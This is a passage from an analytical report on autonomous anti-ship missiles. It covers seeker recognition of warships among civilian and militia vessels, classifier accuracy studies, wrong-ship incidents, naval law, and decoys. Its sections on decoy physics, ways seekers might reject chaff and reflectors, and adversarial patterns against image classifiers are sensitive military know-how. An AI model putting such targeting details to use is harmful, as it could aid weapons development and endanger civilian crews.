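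Earlier experiments suggest that Tomahawk targeting has improved since the 1980s. Microwaves & RF describes a Tomahawk sensor that identified a target by its radio signals in a crowded signal environment, and a two-way satellite link through which a controller can redirect the missile to another target in flight. The original anti-ship version also had a receiver for enemy radars, but the launching crew could not correct a mistake after launch.

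### Chinese anti-ship missiles

There is much less public evidence about Chinese seekers. The US Department of Defense's annual reports list several Chinese anti-ship cruise missiles, including the subsonic YJ-83, the supersonic YJ-12 and the YJ-18, which destroyers and submarines carry. Outside analysts generally believe that these missiles use radar to home in on their targets, but China does not publish how they choose among several ships.

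The same American reports give more detail on how China would locate its targets. Long-range missiles need information from beyond the horizon, and the reports describe Chinese investment in surveillance and communications to supply it. This network resembles the one behind the original anti-ship Tomahawk but has far better satellites. Because its missiles depend on communications links, China has a reason to protect its own as well as to attack those of its enemies.

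China has also built ballistic missiles for use against ships, the DF-21D and DF-26. Their speed greatly reduces the area they must search. If a flight of 1,500 kilometres takes about 12 minutes, a 30-knot ship moves at most 6 miles in that time, which leaves about 110 square miles to search. But the same speed gives the warhead's seeker very little time to examine what is there. China fired missiles of both types into the South China Sea in August 2020, but public evidence that either can hit a moving ship is weak. China paraded new anti-ship missiles in Beijing in September 2025, but observers can't tell from a parade how well they recognise targets.

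### Cheaper weapons that recognise ships

Ship recognition no longer requires a missile as expensive as LRASM. The US Air Force's Quicksink programme adds a radar and infrared seeker to an ordinary guided bomb. An F-15E destroyed a target vessel with one in April 2022, and a B-2 bomber used another against the retired assault ship Tarawa in July 2024. An Air Force animation shows the seeker measuring a ship's length and comparing it with stored data. The sinkings are solid evidence that the bomb can hit a ship, but the animation only illustrates how it is meant to identify the right one. An aircraft must carry the bomb fairly close to its target, so the crew has recent information about what is there.

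The software that recognises trucks in Ukraine could help much smaller weapons find ships. A destroyer about 150 metres long fills as much of a camera's view from 25 kilometres as a 6-metre truck does from 1 kilometre. In clear weather, a cheap camera could therefore see a ship from far enough away for the weapon to steer towards it. The camera would have to be closer to tell a destroyer from a large coast guard vessel, because that depends on details such as masts and missile launchers. Spray, haze and a rolling or bouncing platform would shorten the camera's range further.

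Developers and governments already describe weapons of this kind, including Ukraine's Sea Baby boat with its AI-assisted targeting. In September 2025, Taiwan's main weapons institute displayed a version of the Barracuda-500, a small cruise missile from the American company Anduril. The institute hopes to build the missiles for about $216,000 each and use them against warships. Neither description is evidence of how well the weapon can tell one ship from another.

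No error rate is available for cheap weapons in mixed traffic, and no public test shows one rejecting close to the 199 in 200 wrong ships that crowded water would require. A maker could truthfully advertise that its drone recognises ships even if the drone rejected only four out of five of the wrong ones.

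## Telling warships from civilian and militia vessels

A weapon searching crowded water for a particular warship has to reject every other vessel it encounters. If the weapon selects its own targets, this is a merchant crew's only protection from attack. Warships differ from civilian vessels in shape, equipment and behaviour, but many of these differences disappear at a distance, in bad weather or when a captain wants to hide them. Some vessels that look civilian are lawful targets, for reasons a seeker cannot observe.

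### What a weapon can observe

AGARD lists detection, recognition and identification as separate parts of acquiring a target. A radar may detect a ship at 20 miles without providing enough detail to recognise it as a warship, let alone identify its class or nationality.

**Radar size and shape.** A simple radar seeker measures the strength of an echo and roughly where it came from. A sharper radar also measures how the echo varies along the ship, with peaks where masts, cranes and superstructure reflect strongly. This is called a range profile. It covers only the part of the ship's length that lies along the radar's line of sight:

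**apparent length ≈ L × cos α**

Here L is the ship's length and α is the angle between its heading and the line of sight. A Chinese Type 052D destroyer, which is about 157 metres long, appears only about 79 metres long at an angle of 60 degrees, much like a small cargo ship seen end-on. Size is therefore good evidence for ruling out a fishing boat, but not a freighter.

**Infrared or visual outline.** *IFShip* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists the visible features of eight military and eight civilian ship types, to train software that classifies ships in images taken from above. Gun turrets, flat-panel radars, missile launch cells and helicopter decks appear only in the military lists. But the lists for cruisers, destroyers and frigates are identical, so these features are much better for telling a destroyer from a tanker than from a frigate.

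Details also disappear quickly with distance. If a camera 2,560 pixels wide covers 30 degrees, a destroyer seen from the side at 10 nautical miles appears about 40 pixels long and 10 high. A narrower lens would enlarge it but show less of the sea. Infrared cameras work at night, but *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) notes that their images contain little texture or structure. Fishing boats give off little heat, according to *Unified Restoration-Perception Learning* (2026), so an infrared seeker may have trouble even detecting them.

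A signal from a fire-control radar, which aims weapons, is strong evidence of a warship. The absence of a signal proves little, because a warship may be limiting its transmissions to avoid detection (emission control).

Large merchant ships and passenger ships must broadcast their identity over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), but small craft generally don't have to. Crews enter the ship's name and type by hand, and *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) calls those entries unreliable in practice. The lack of a broadcast is also weak evidence that a vessel is military. Paolo and colleagues found that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data. A weapon could treat a civilian broadcast as a reason not to attack, but then a warship could protect itself by sending a false one.

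**Speed and formation.** Few cargo ships can travel at 30 knots, but warships spend much of their time at speeds that cargo ships can match. A missile also has little time to measure a ship's movement, and a ship at 15 knots moves only about 460 metres in one minute. Warships often sail in formation, but fishing boats gather in fleets and merchant ships follow each other along shipping lanes.

Motion can still expose a vessel whose appearance is misleading. Reifschneider tested this from the defender's side by taking recorded tracks of ordinary vessels and replacing the last part of each with a simulated attack by an uncrewed boat. Among boats that looked recreational and headed straight for the target at 15–20 knots, a simple speed limit flagged 12 per cent, while a limit on how quickly the boat approached the target flagged 94–95 per cent. This works for a port because an attacker has to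 approach it, but an anti-ship weapon searches for vessels that may have no reason to approach anything.

### How well software classifies ships

*Ship classification from overhead imagery using synthetic data and domain adaptation* (Ward, Harguess and Hilton, 2019) called the problem "largely unsolved" after a decade of research. The three researchers, from a US Navy laboratory, blamed a shortage of labelled images. They used a game engine to generate 200,000 artificial ones, which considerably improved results when real examples were scarce. Software has improved since, but a high score on familiar ships is still a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones.

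*Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026) tested six pretrained models on two public collections of satellite radar images. One collection had 2,626 images with details down to about 1.5 metres, and the other had 7,267 with details down to about 20 metres. The models had to sort the ships into cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels, and the test included no warships.

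Most of the ships were cargo ships, so the study also reported balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for each type. Random guessing would score 33 per cent. The best model scored 73.4 per cent on the sharper images and 53.2 per cent on the coarser ones, in both cases after training on the same collection.

Performance fell sharply when the researchers trained a model on the coarse images and tested it on the sharp ones. The model with the highest overall accuracy classified 64.5 per cent of the images correctly, but its balanced accuracy was only 33.3 per cent because it recognised 99.8 per cent of the cargo ships and none of the tankers or fishing vessels. Cargo ships made up 64.5 per cent of the test images, so labelling every image "cargo ship" would have been about as accurate.

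The study also removed one ship type from training and tested whether the software's uncertainty rose when it was shown that type. On a scale where 50 per cent is chance and 100 per cent is perfect, the best method scored between 58 and 88 per cent, depending on the missing type and the collection. A weapon in wartime would face the same problem whenever it detected a type of vessel that its developers had left out of training.

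A missile's seeker gets much closer to the ship than a satellite does, so satellite images don't directly test how well a seeker would perform. Sharper images help. *A Survey on SAR ship classification using Deep Learning* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that scored 94 per cent on a combined measure of missed ships and false alarms, using satellite images with 3-metre resolution. But the survey, which covered 49 studies, found that scarce and unbalanced data, ships that look alike and unreliable AIS labels remained problems throughout the field.

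Range profiles are closer to what a radar seeker could measure. *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* (Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab, 2026) describes software trained to identify individual ships from two collections of measured profiles. One collection covered 100 ships, many of similar size, and the other covered a more varied set of 93.

| Information given to the software | 100 similar ships | 93 varied ships |
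|---|---|---|
| One profile | 64% | 74% |
| One profile and the true viewing angle | 69–74% | 78–79% |
| Several profiles and an estimated viewing angle | 93–97% | 87–90% |

These results are impressive because picking one ship out of about 100 is harder than telling a warship from a freighter. They are good evidence that a weapon should observe a ship more than once and account for the viewing angle. But the software had been trained on other profiles of every ship in the test, and it always had to choose one of those ships. The researchers also warn that some ships in the first collection may have appeared mostly at particular angles, which would make them easier to recognise. They assembled the sequences from separate moments to cover more angles, whereas a missile flying straight at a ship views it from nearly the same angle throughout.

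Weather and distance make ships hard to see clearly, let alone classify. For *WUTDet*, Liang, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected 100,576 images of ships in conditions including fog, glare, rain and low light. They labelled all 381,378 vessels "ship", partly because many were too small to sort reliably into types. More than a third covered 1,024 pixels or fewer, the area of a 32-by-32 square. The destroyer 10 miles from the camera in the earlier example covers about 400 pixels.

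Infrared detectors can perform much worse on unfamiliar images. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports that one detector found 70 to 93 per cent of targets in three standard test sets, but only 30 per cent in satellite images of tiny ships. The detector also wrongly marked about 5.7 per cent of all pixels in the satellite images as targets, compared with less than 0.02 per cent in the other sets.

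Software that can return "unknown" instead of always naming a ship type is a useful safeguard. Guo and colleagues criticise ordinary classifiers for naming a type even when the image is too blurred for a person to do so, and they designed theirs to give the reason when it cannot identify a ship. A weapon using such software could be programmed not to attack ships classified as "unknown", although it would then miss more warships in fog.

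### Rare warships and false alarms

Even an accurate classifier can flag many wrong targets if warships are rare. Suppose five of the 100 vessels in an area are warships, and the software classifies both warships and other vessels correctly 95 per cent of the time. On average, it flags 4.75 warships and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 95 vessels, which is also 4.75, so half its targets are wrong.

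In general:

**share of targets that are warships = (W × s) / (W × s + C × f)**

Here W is the number of warships, s is the share of them that the software recognises, C is the number of other vessels, and f is the share of those that it misreads as warships.

| Warships among 100 vessels | Warships recognised | Others misread | Share of targets that are warships |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 16% |
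| 5 | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 95% | 0.5% | 91% |
| 5 | 50% | 0.5% | 84% |
| 60 | 95% | 5% | 97% |

The weapon in the fourth row fails to recognise half the warships but rarely attacks anything else. Warships make up a far larger share of its targets than they do for the weapon in the second row, even though a maker could advertise the second as "95 per cent accurate". In crowded water, the rate at which software mistakes civilian vessels for warships matters much more than the rate at which it recognises warships.

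The assumed 5 per cent error rate is plausible. Reifschneider's two motion checks together raised false alarms on 4.9 per cent of ordinary vessels and 12.3 per cent of recreational ones. A port can respond to a false alarm by sending a patrol boat to look, but a weapon without a data link has no such option.

A second look could greatly reduce mistakes if its errors were independent of the first look's. If each look were 95 per cent accurate and the software targeted a vessel only when both identified it as a warship, it would misread 0.25 per cent of civilian vessels, and 95 per cent of its targets would be warships. But a ferry that resembles a landing ship in one image will probably resemble it in the next. Combining different kinds of evidence, such as a vessel's outline and a fire-control radar signal, is more promising because the same mistake is less likely to affect both.

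Proving that the error rate is low enough would also take a lot of testing. To be 95 per cent confident that software misreads fewer than 0.5 per cent of civilian vessels, testers would have to see it classify about 600 different ones without a mistake. That sample would have to represent the traffic, weather and viewing angles of a real war.

### Three ships hit by mistake

Anti-ship missiles have hit the wrong vessel in exercises and combat. In December 1988, a US Navy fighter fired a Harpoon without an explosive warhead at a target ship northwest of the Hawaiian island of Kauai. The missile instead hit the Jag Vivek, an Indian merchant ship, and killed a crewman. The Los Angeles Times report *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988) quotes the Navy's explanation that the ship was close enough to the missile's path for the missile "to guide on it instead of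 the original target". A second Los Angeles Times report, *Missile Kills Merchant Ship’s Crewman*, also says the guidance system locked onto the ship.

The Navy said the Jag Vivek had entered an area it had closed to merchant traffic. The captain said he was following a course the Navy had given him, and that the missile range had told him 40 minutes earlier that he was clear of the danger. Whoever was right, the Navy was relying on the area being clear of other ships, because the missile had little ability to tell ships apart. The Jag Vivek was 550 feet (168 metres) long, slightly longer than a modern Chinese destroyer, so checking its size would probably not have saved it.

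The best-known wartime case happened off Lebanon on 14 July 2006. Hezbollah fired at least two C-802 radar-guided missiles, or Iranian copies of them, at the Israeli corvette Hanit. One hit the corvette and killed four sailors. Another hit a Cambodian-flagged merchant ship farther out to sea. The Jerusalem Post's *Sailor killed, three missing as Hizbullah, helped by Iran, fires missile* reports that this ship sank 60 kilometres off the coast and that its 12 Egyptian crew members survived. Globes (2006), describing the Israeli investigation, agrees that Hezbollah fired both missiles at the warship. (The U.S. Naval Institute (2006) dates the attack to 21 July, which cannot be right, because Globes published its account of the investigation on 20 July.)

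Accounts differ on why the missile missed the Hanit. The U.S. Naval Institute describes indications that Hezbollah deliberately fired it high to distract the corvette's defences. Carlson, in *Attack on INS Hanit*, thinks this unlikely because the C-802 cannot fly high after its initial climb. In his reconstruction, the Hanit was 16 kilometres away, just beyond the missile's minimum range of 15, and the missile did not descend in time for its radar to find the ship. It flew over the Hanit and continued until it detected the merchant ship Moonlight.

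Carlson adds that the Hanit's shape reduced its radar echo, making it harder to detect. He believes the missile that hit the ship homed in on a large crane on the stern. His analysis of the damage is detailed, but he partly inferred the missile's flight path. If he is right, a weapon that relies on echo strength may be more likely to detect an ordinary freighter than a warship shaped to avoid radar.

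The third and deadliest case occurred on 10 May 2020, when a missile hit the Iranian navy's support ship Konarak during an Iranian exercise in the Gulf of Oman, killing 19 sailors and injuring 15. *Iran Sinks Warship, Kills 19 in Friendly Fire Incident* (Dahlgren, 2020) says the frigate Jamaran fired a Noor, the Iranian version of the C-802, at a target released by the Konarak, which had stayed too close. According to DW's *Iran missile strikes own ship* (2020), state television said the Konarak had been putting out targets when it was hit.

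Janes is more cautious, noting that the navy's statements gave no details of the accident and that the account of the target came from unofficial reports. State media said the Konarak sank, but the navy said it had towed the ship away for investigation. No public evidence shows whether the missile's radar switched from the target to the Konarak or the frigate's crew aimed at the wrong vessel. Either way, software that only distinguished military from civilian vessels would not have protected the Konarak, which was a military vessel.

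These cases are good evidence that a radar-guided missile may home on whatever suitable echo it finds, even when people intended it to hit something else. They can't provide an error rate without the number of correct firings, and they don't show how newer missiles with imaging seekers would perform.

### Civilian vessels with military roles

Even a classifier that never mistook a freighter for a frigate could not determine which freighters are military targets. Reifschneider describes confirmed Houthi attacks in the Red Sea that used fishing boats resembling the civilian boats working along the same coast. Some of the attack boats carried dummies that made them look crewed. Software that labelled such a vessel "fishing boat" would describe its appearance correctly but fail to identify it as an attack boat.

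China's maritime militia creates the same difficulty on a larger scale. It consists of fishing and other civilian-looking vessels organised to support the state's naval aims. Some crews fish for a living and serve part-time, while others work mainly for the militia. In March 2021, the Philippines reported about 220 vessels at Whitsun Reef in the South China Sea and said it believed militia crews were operating them. China said they were fishing boats sheltering from bad weather.

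The US Department of Defense's annual reports describe 84 large militia fishing vessels with reinforced hulls and space for ammunition. A seeker might recognise some of them by their size or water cannon, but a trawler whose crew is radioing the positions of American warships may look exactly like any other trawler.

Ferries and cargo ships have military uses too. The same American reports describe Chinese exercises in which civilian vehicle ferries carried troops and armoured vehicles, and an invasion of Taiwan would probably need many such ships. An observer in port can see tanks drive aboard, but a missile's sensors can detect only the outside of the ferry at sea. Since about 2010, Russia has marketed a missile launcher that fits inside a shipping container, so a container ship may carry weapons without visible launch cells.

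Coast guard ships fall between warships and civilian or militia vessels. China transferred 22 naval corvettes to its coast guard and removed their missiles. The transferred ships have nearly the same hulls as corvettes that remained in the navy, but their role in a war would depend on their orders.

### When a merchant or fishing vessel becomes a lawful target

The law of naval warfare allows attacks on enemy warships because they are warships, even when they are anchored or sailing home, but not after they surrender. A merchant ship is a civilian object unless it becomes a military objective, meaning that it makes an effective contribution to military action and that attacking it offers a definite military advantage.

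The San Remo Manual, which legal and naval experts completed in 1994, lists activities that can make an enemy merchant ship a military objective. Governments and lawyers often use the manual as a guide, though it isn't a treaty.

| Activity | What a weapon's sensors might observe |
|---|---|
| Taking part in hostilities, such as laying mines or cutting undersea cables | The activity itself, if it happens while the weapon is watching |
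| Carrying troops or resupplying warships | A transfer alongside a warship, but not troops below deck |
| Helping the enemy gather intelligence or communicate | A radio transmission, but rarely its purpose |
| Sailing in a convoy escorted by enemy warships | Warships nearby, though a shared route can look similar |
| Refusing an order to stop or resisting a search | Continued movement, but not whether the crew received an order |
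| Carrying weapons that could damage a warship | Guns on deck, but not missiles inside containers |
| Otherwise contributing to military action, for example by carrying military materials | Very little, because the evidence is in the hold or in intelligence reports |

A sensor can establish some of these facts in favourable conditions, but most depend on cargo, orders or earlier behaviour. People with access to port photographs, intercepted messages and shipping records can judge them much better, and can designate the ferry as a target before launch. The weapon then has to find that particular ferry again, which is difficult, but it does not have to decide whether ferries are lawful targets.

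Small coastal fishing boats have had special protection since at least a 1907 Hague convention. They lose it if they take part in hostilities, and the convention also bars its parties from exploiting the boats' harmless appearance for military purposes. Large militia trawlers working hundreds of kilometres offshore would not qualify as coastal boats, but an attacker would still need a legal reason to treat them as military objectives.

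China's defence law counts the militia among the country's armed forces, so one could argue that every militia vessel is a lawful target in wartime. The narrower and safer view is that the vessel's actual use matters, since a part-time militiaman may spend most of the year fishing on a boat that nobody has assigned to the navy. Neither view is much use for programming a seeker, which cannot detect whether the crew belong to the militia or how the boat has recently been used.

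Governments also disagree about when a merchant ship's cargo makes it a lawful target. The US Navy's legal handbook allows attacks on some merchant ships that support the enemy's ability to sustain a war, which could include tankers exporting oil. Many lawyers outside the United States consider that too broad. Programming a weapon to attack tankers would therefore rely on a disputed legal judgment, even if the weapon recognised every tanker correctly.

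The rules for neutral merchant ships are stricter still, and a ship's nationality is often hard to establish because its owner, flag and crew may all come from different countries. The Cambodian-flagged ship in 2006, for example, had an Egyptian crew.

Under the San Remo Manual, an attacker who is unsure whether a normally protected civilian vessel is contributing to military action must presume that it is not. Hospital ships and passenger ships carrying only civilians also have special protection. A hospital ship's white paint and red crosses help identify it on camera in daylight, but radar cannot detect these markings.

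### Whether the sea is easier than a city

Supporters of autonomous anti-ship weapons can reasonably argue that automatic recognition is much easier at sea than in a city. Ships have no buildings to hide behind, and no civilian vessel looks much like an aircraft carrier. A large warship is also a lawful target because of its status, so software doesn't have to judge whether its crew is about to fight.

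The arithmetic supports this argument in the open ocean. After a 300-mile flight, a 500-knot missile would have to search an area containing an average of 0.24 other vessels. If the target warship is also there and the software classifies 95 per cent of both warships and other vessels correctly, about 99 per cent of the vessels it flags as warships will be warships. In China's coastal waters, where the same area would contain 28 to 56 other vessels, the share falls to between 25 and 40 per cent. Escorts would raise these figures if the attacker considered them acceptable targets, and wartime changes in traffic could raise or lower them.

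The argument is therefore good for a weapon that attacks only large warships far from shipping lanes. It is much weaker for one that targets small craft near Taiwan, where militia trawlers and ordinary trawlers may be side by side. An invasion fleet is a mixed case because warships would be common enough that false alarms would matter less, but many of the vessels most important to the invasion could be civilian ferries.

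Even a warship of a recognisable design may belong to a country that is not fighting. Pakistan operates four frigates closely related to China's Type 054A, and France and Taiwan operate La Fayette-design frigates. A seeker that reliably recognised these designs could still attack a neutral navy's ship, unless people had established that no such ship was in the area.

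## Decoys against autonomous seekers

A warship under attack deliberately draws the missile's seeker towards a decoy, whereas the Jag Vivek and the Moonlight attracted missiles unintentionally. A missile without a data link has to distinguish the decoy from a ship by itself. If it fails, it may be wasted on a cloud of metal strips, or fly through the cloud and hit another ship.

### How each decoy works

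| Deception | What the weapon perceives | What a second sensor would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chaff | A radar echo as strong as a ship's | A camera shows no hull |
| Floating reflectors | One strong echo, or several spaced like masts and superstructure | A camera shows small floats |
| Hovering active decoy | A ship's echo, moving away from the real ship | A camera shows a small rocket above the water |
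| Flare or floating heat source | A bright, hot spot | Radar finds no large metal object there |
| Copied radar signal | A warship's radar on a certain bearing | Radar or a camera finds a buoy or small boat |
| False AIS track | Usually nothing, because it misleads whoever aims the weapon | A satellite or patrol aircraft finds empty water |

**Chaff** is a cloud of thin metal-coated strips, each about half as long as the radar's wavelength. Against a seeker working at 10 gigahertz, the strips are about 1.5 centimetres long. A ship can fire chaff some distance away before the seeker switches on, so that the seeker finds the cloud first. It can also fire chaff close by after the seeker has locked on. The echoes from the ship and the cloud then merge, and the seeker may follow the cloud as it drifts downwind while the ship sails out of it.

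**A corner reflector** consists of three metal plates at right angles, which send radar waves back the way they came. With triangular plates, its greatest echo is:

**σ = 4πa⁴ / (3λ²)**

Here σ is the echo expressed as an area, a is the length of the edges where the plates meet, and λ is the radar's wavelength. With 1-metre edges and a 3-centimetre wavelength, σ is about 4,650 square metres, comparable to the echo of a small ship. *CSBBNet* (2025), a Chinese study of reflectors in radar images, explains that changing the number and spacing of reflectors lets them imitate different types of ship.

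An active decoy transmits its own false echo. Nulka, which the Australian and US navies use, is a rocket that hovers and moves away from the ship while transmitting. When a missile approached the destroyer USS Mason off Yemen in October 2016, the ship launched a Nulka and also fired interceptors. Public accounts don't establish which defeated the missile.

A repeater, which records a radar pulse and sends it back late, can also make a false ship appear at a different distance. Each microsecond of delay adds 150 metres to the apparent distance. *Frequency Diverse Arrays* (2026), a survey of radar theory, describes a countermeasure in which the radar's antennas transmit on slightly different frequencies. A repeater's false echoes then generally can't match a real ship in both range and angle, unless the enemy knows the frequency differences and the target's details precisely.

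**Heat sources** work best against a simple infrared seeker that steers towards the hottest point. A seeker that forms an image can reject a flare because the flare lacks a ship's outline. A crew can instead try to hide the ship's outline. Defense and Freedom (2018), a military blog, lists smoke that blocks several kinds of sensor and lasers that dazzle infrared ones. Both may leave the seeker searching for another target, though neither creates a false one.

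**False radar signals** work because a passive sensor measures direction much better than distance. A decoy transmitting with a hundredth of a destroyer's power produces an equally strong signal at the sensor if it is ten times closer. A missile such as LRASM could identify the decoy by pointing its infrared sensor along the bearing, but only once it was close enough for that sensor to detect a hull.

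**False AIS tracks** mislead the attacker before launch. In June 2021, AIS data showed the British destroyer Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen approaching Sevastopol, while live webcams showed both in port at Odesa. An attacker who relied on such a track could send a weapon to an area where the only ship was a freighter.

A second sensor helps a seeker only if the decoy doesn't deceive that sensor too. A defender could put a reflector, a heater and a radar transmitter on the same uncrewed boat, but each addition makes the decoy more expensive, so the defender can afford fewer decoys.

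### Combat results

Schulte (1994), in *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles*, compiled the attacks he could document from 1967 to 1992.

| Target | Hits per missile fired | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Could not defend itself | 57.5 of 63 | 91% |
| Could have defended itself but did not | 26 of 38 | 68% |
| Defended itself | 32 of 121 | 26% |

(The half is a near miss that sank a wooden fishing boat.)

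These defences were mostly decoys, jamming and manoeuvre, and Schulte found only one confirmed case of a ship shooting a missile down. But 47 of the 121 missiles in the last row were Styx missiles that Syria and Egypt fired at Israeli vessels in 1973, all of which missed. Overt Defense's *Behind a Tin Foil Shield* (2019) calls the Styx's radar seeker rudimentary. Without those 47, the hit rate against defended ships rises to 43 per cent, close to the 45 per cent Schulte gives for attacks from 1982 onwards.

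Even the later figures are old. Steven Wills of the Center for Maritime Strategy points out that the data include no modern missiles or air defences and most of the victims were small ships. In his early estimates for the Red Sea campaign that began in November 2023, only 2 to 5 per cent of attacks on defenceless ships produced a hit. The Houthis' missiles were mostly old designs or home-built, and the low hit rate shows how much the missile matters.

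The 1973 war also showed that a real ship can serve as a decoy. In two battles, Syrian missile boats hid behind merchant ships and came out to fire. The Israelis fired 16 Gabriel missiles in reply. Eleven hit, but four of those hit merchant ships.

### The loss of the Atlantic Conveyor

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft each fired an Exocet missile at a British carrier group. The ships launched chaff. A defence minister later told Parliament that the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" and then locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor, which was at the edge of their search area (Hansard, 1983). She was a container ship requisitioned to carry aircraft and stores. Both missiles hit her and twelve men died. She sank on 28 May, according to Think Defence, a British blog that quotes the official Board of Inquiry.

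Schulte names the frigate Ambuscade as the original target, but *Atlantic Conveyor*, a web page based on research by Gordon Brooks, argues that the pilots had picked the carrier Hermes, the largest echo on their radar. In this reconstruction, the missiles switched on their seekers about five miles from Hermes' original position and may have followed chaff at first, then discarded it and searched again. Hermes had turned her bow towards them to reduce her echo. The Atlantic Conveyor had no chaff of her own and was turning the wrong way, apparently because of a mistaken order, so she offered a larger echo than the carrier.

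Brooks describes her as almost side-on to the missiles, but the Board of Inquiry put her heading at about 90 degrees when they struck. If they came from 310 degrees, the bearing on which Brooks says the British detected them, nearly two-thirds of her length was exposed to them. That is less than if she had been side-on, but far more than if she had been bow-on or stern-on.

The missiles therefore missed the warships because of chaff, but they hit this ship partly because of her position and angle. She was carrying helicopters and cluster bombs for the British forces, so she was probably a lawful target. But neither pilot had chosen her, and the missiles would have responded the same way to a neutral freighter with an equally large echo.

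A decoyed missile doesn't always hit another ship. Five days later, according to the Royal Naval Association's *30 May*, chaff decoyed an Exocet that had locked on to the frigate Avenger, and the missile fell into the sea.

Statistics on decoys can hide the difference between these two outcomes. Schulte enters the two missiles of 25 May in his tables twice, once as misses against the Ambuscade and once as hits on the Atlantic Conveyor. Counted as misses, they support his conclusion that chaff and similar measures diverted every missile they were used against. A commander worried about civilian ships needs to know how many of those missiles went on to hit something else, which his tables don't show separately.

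### Recognising reflectors and misleading image classifiers

Much of the recent open research on recognising floating reflectors is Chinese. One promising clue is movement, because a ship rolls as a single rigid object while waves move each float in a group separately. *Corner Reflector Array Jamming Discrimination Using Multi-Dimensional Micro-Motion Features* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines measurements of this movement with features learned by a small neural network. The method outperformed the alternatives, but only in simulations.

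Real waves may make the problem harder. Wu, Pang and colleagues report that in moderate to high seas, radar reflections between the water and a 20-sided reflector can resemble those from a ship, and that traditional identification methods then perform worse. Most existing methods also need a long observation time and views from many angles, according to *A Novel EV-ELM-Based Recognition Method for Ship and Corner Reflector Array* (Fang, Zhang and Hua, 2025), but a missile flying straight at its target has neither.

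*CSBBNet* describes a network trained to find crosses instead of the usual rectangles, because single reflectors typically appear as bright crosses in detailed radar images. Aircraft and satellites take most of these images, so the method may be more useful for checking a target before launch than for a small seeker in its last seconds of flight.

A defender can also try to mislead software that classifies camera images, by adding a pattern to an object that makes the software misclassify it, even though a person would still recognise it. In a 2018 experiment, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier would mistake it for a different sign they had chosen. It did so in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. They designed the stickers with knowledge of the classifier, and the camera passed close to the sign.

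Neither condition would usually hold at sea. In the previous section's example, a destroyer 10 miles from the camera was about 40 pixels long, so each pixel covered about 4 metres of hull. A pattern with smaller details would blur at that distance, and a painted one might not show up in infrared. At 1 mile, each pixel would cover about 40 centimetres, and a painted pattern could matter. The defender would still need to know a good deal about the software, perhaps from a captured missile.

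### Where to set the threshold

A seeker that compares what it detects with a stored description needs a threshold for how close a match must be before it attacks. Suppose it scores every object from 0 to 100 and attacks only those above the threshold. Warships score 70 on average, decoys 60 and civilian ships 45, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The area contains one warship, four decoys and 40 civilian ships. These numbers are invented to illustrate a general pattern.

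| Threshold | Warships accepted | Decoys accepted | Civilian ships accepted | Share of accepted objects that are warships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 16% | 2% | 0.02% | 61% |
| 70 | 50% | 16% | 0.6% | 36% |
| 60 | 84% | 50% | 7% | 15% |
| 50 | 98% | 84% | 31% | 6% |

At the strictest setting, the weapon almost never accepts a civilian ship as a target, but it rejects five out of six warships. At the loosest, it rarely rejects a warship, but it accepts about 12 of the 40 civilian ships. Good decoys can therefore protect a fleet even when the seeker rejects them, because the strict setting needed to do so also rejects real warships. If a commander responds by loosening the threshold, civilian crews bear much of the added risk.

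A second sensor improves this trade-off. If the weapon attacks only when two independent sensors each score an object above 60, it accepts 71 per cent of warships, 25 per cent of decoys and 0.4 per cent of civilian ships. About 38 per cent of the objects it accepts are then warships. That share is slightly higher than with a single sensor at a threshold of 70, and the weapon misses far fewer warships.

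The right setting depends on how many civilian ships are nearby. People have to choose it before launch, without knowing which decoys the enemy will use.

### Whether a person would see through the decoy

Decoys give commanders a reason to keep a person involved, because that person may have evidence the weapon lacks. If a patrol aircraft counted four destroyers an hour ago and the seeker now detects seven, some of the seven are probably false. A satellite image can show that an AIS track leads to empty water, and intelligence officers may know that the ship whose radar the weapon has detected is in port.

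But if only the weapon's sensor can detect the target, the operator sees the same misleading echo. People also make such mistakes without software. Off Libya in 1986, US forces fired six Harpoons and three missed. Schulte attributes the misses to "phantom targets" that the Libyans had created. A year later, with no decoy involved, an Iraqi pilot mistook the American frigate Stark for an Iranian warship and hit it with two Exocets, killing 37 sailors.

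Time is the other difficulty. AGARD places countermeasures in the last phase of flight, after the weapon has identified its target. An Exocet flies at about 0.93 times the speed of sound, so the missiles of 25 May would have covered the last five miles in about half a minute. An officer who needed 30 seconds to judge a picture would have answered too late, even if the link had survived the warships' jamming.

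Human review helps much more against some decoys than others. Reflectors, dummy ships, false AIS tracks and copied radar signals can last for hours, long enough for someone to compare them with other evidence before launch or during the flight. Chaff, flares and hovering decoys appear so late that a person can do almost nothing about them.

People can still decide in advance what the missile does when it loses its target or rejects a decoy. It could dive into the sea, which protects other ships but lets a single cloud of chaff defeat an expensive missile. It could search again, but only near where the chosen ship should be. Or it could search everything within view and attack the best match, in which case the software selects the next target.

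## Limiting an attack by area, time and type of target

A commander who will lose contact with a weapon can still decide before launch where it may search, what it may attack and for how long. Setting these limits is the main proposal for keeping people in control without a live link. The software still selects the individual ship, so the weapon is autonomous under US policy, but the commander has tried to keep the set of possible targets small.

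The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, is the best-known supporter of such limits. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) would confine autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as warships, and limit the area, the duration and the number of strikes. It would allow the weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A person should be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off, and where this isn't feasible, the weapon must destroy or disable itself.

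### From the traffic picture to the strike

Suppose a commander expects enemy destroyers to pass through a patch of sea 20 nautical miles square, and wants to send weapons that will have no contact with anyone after launch. (Miles are again nautical.)

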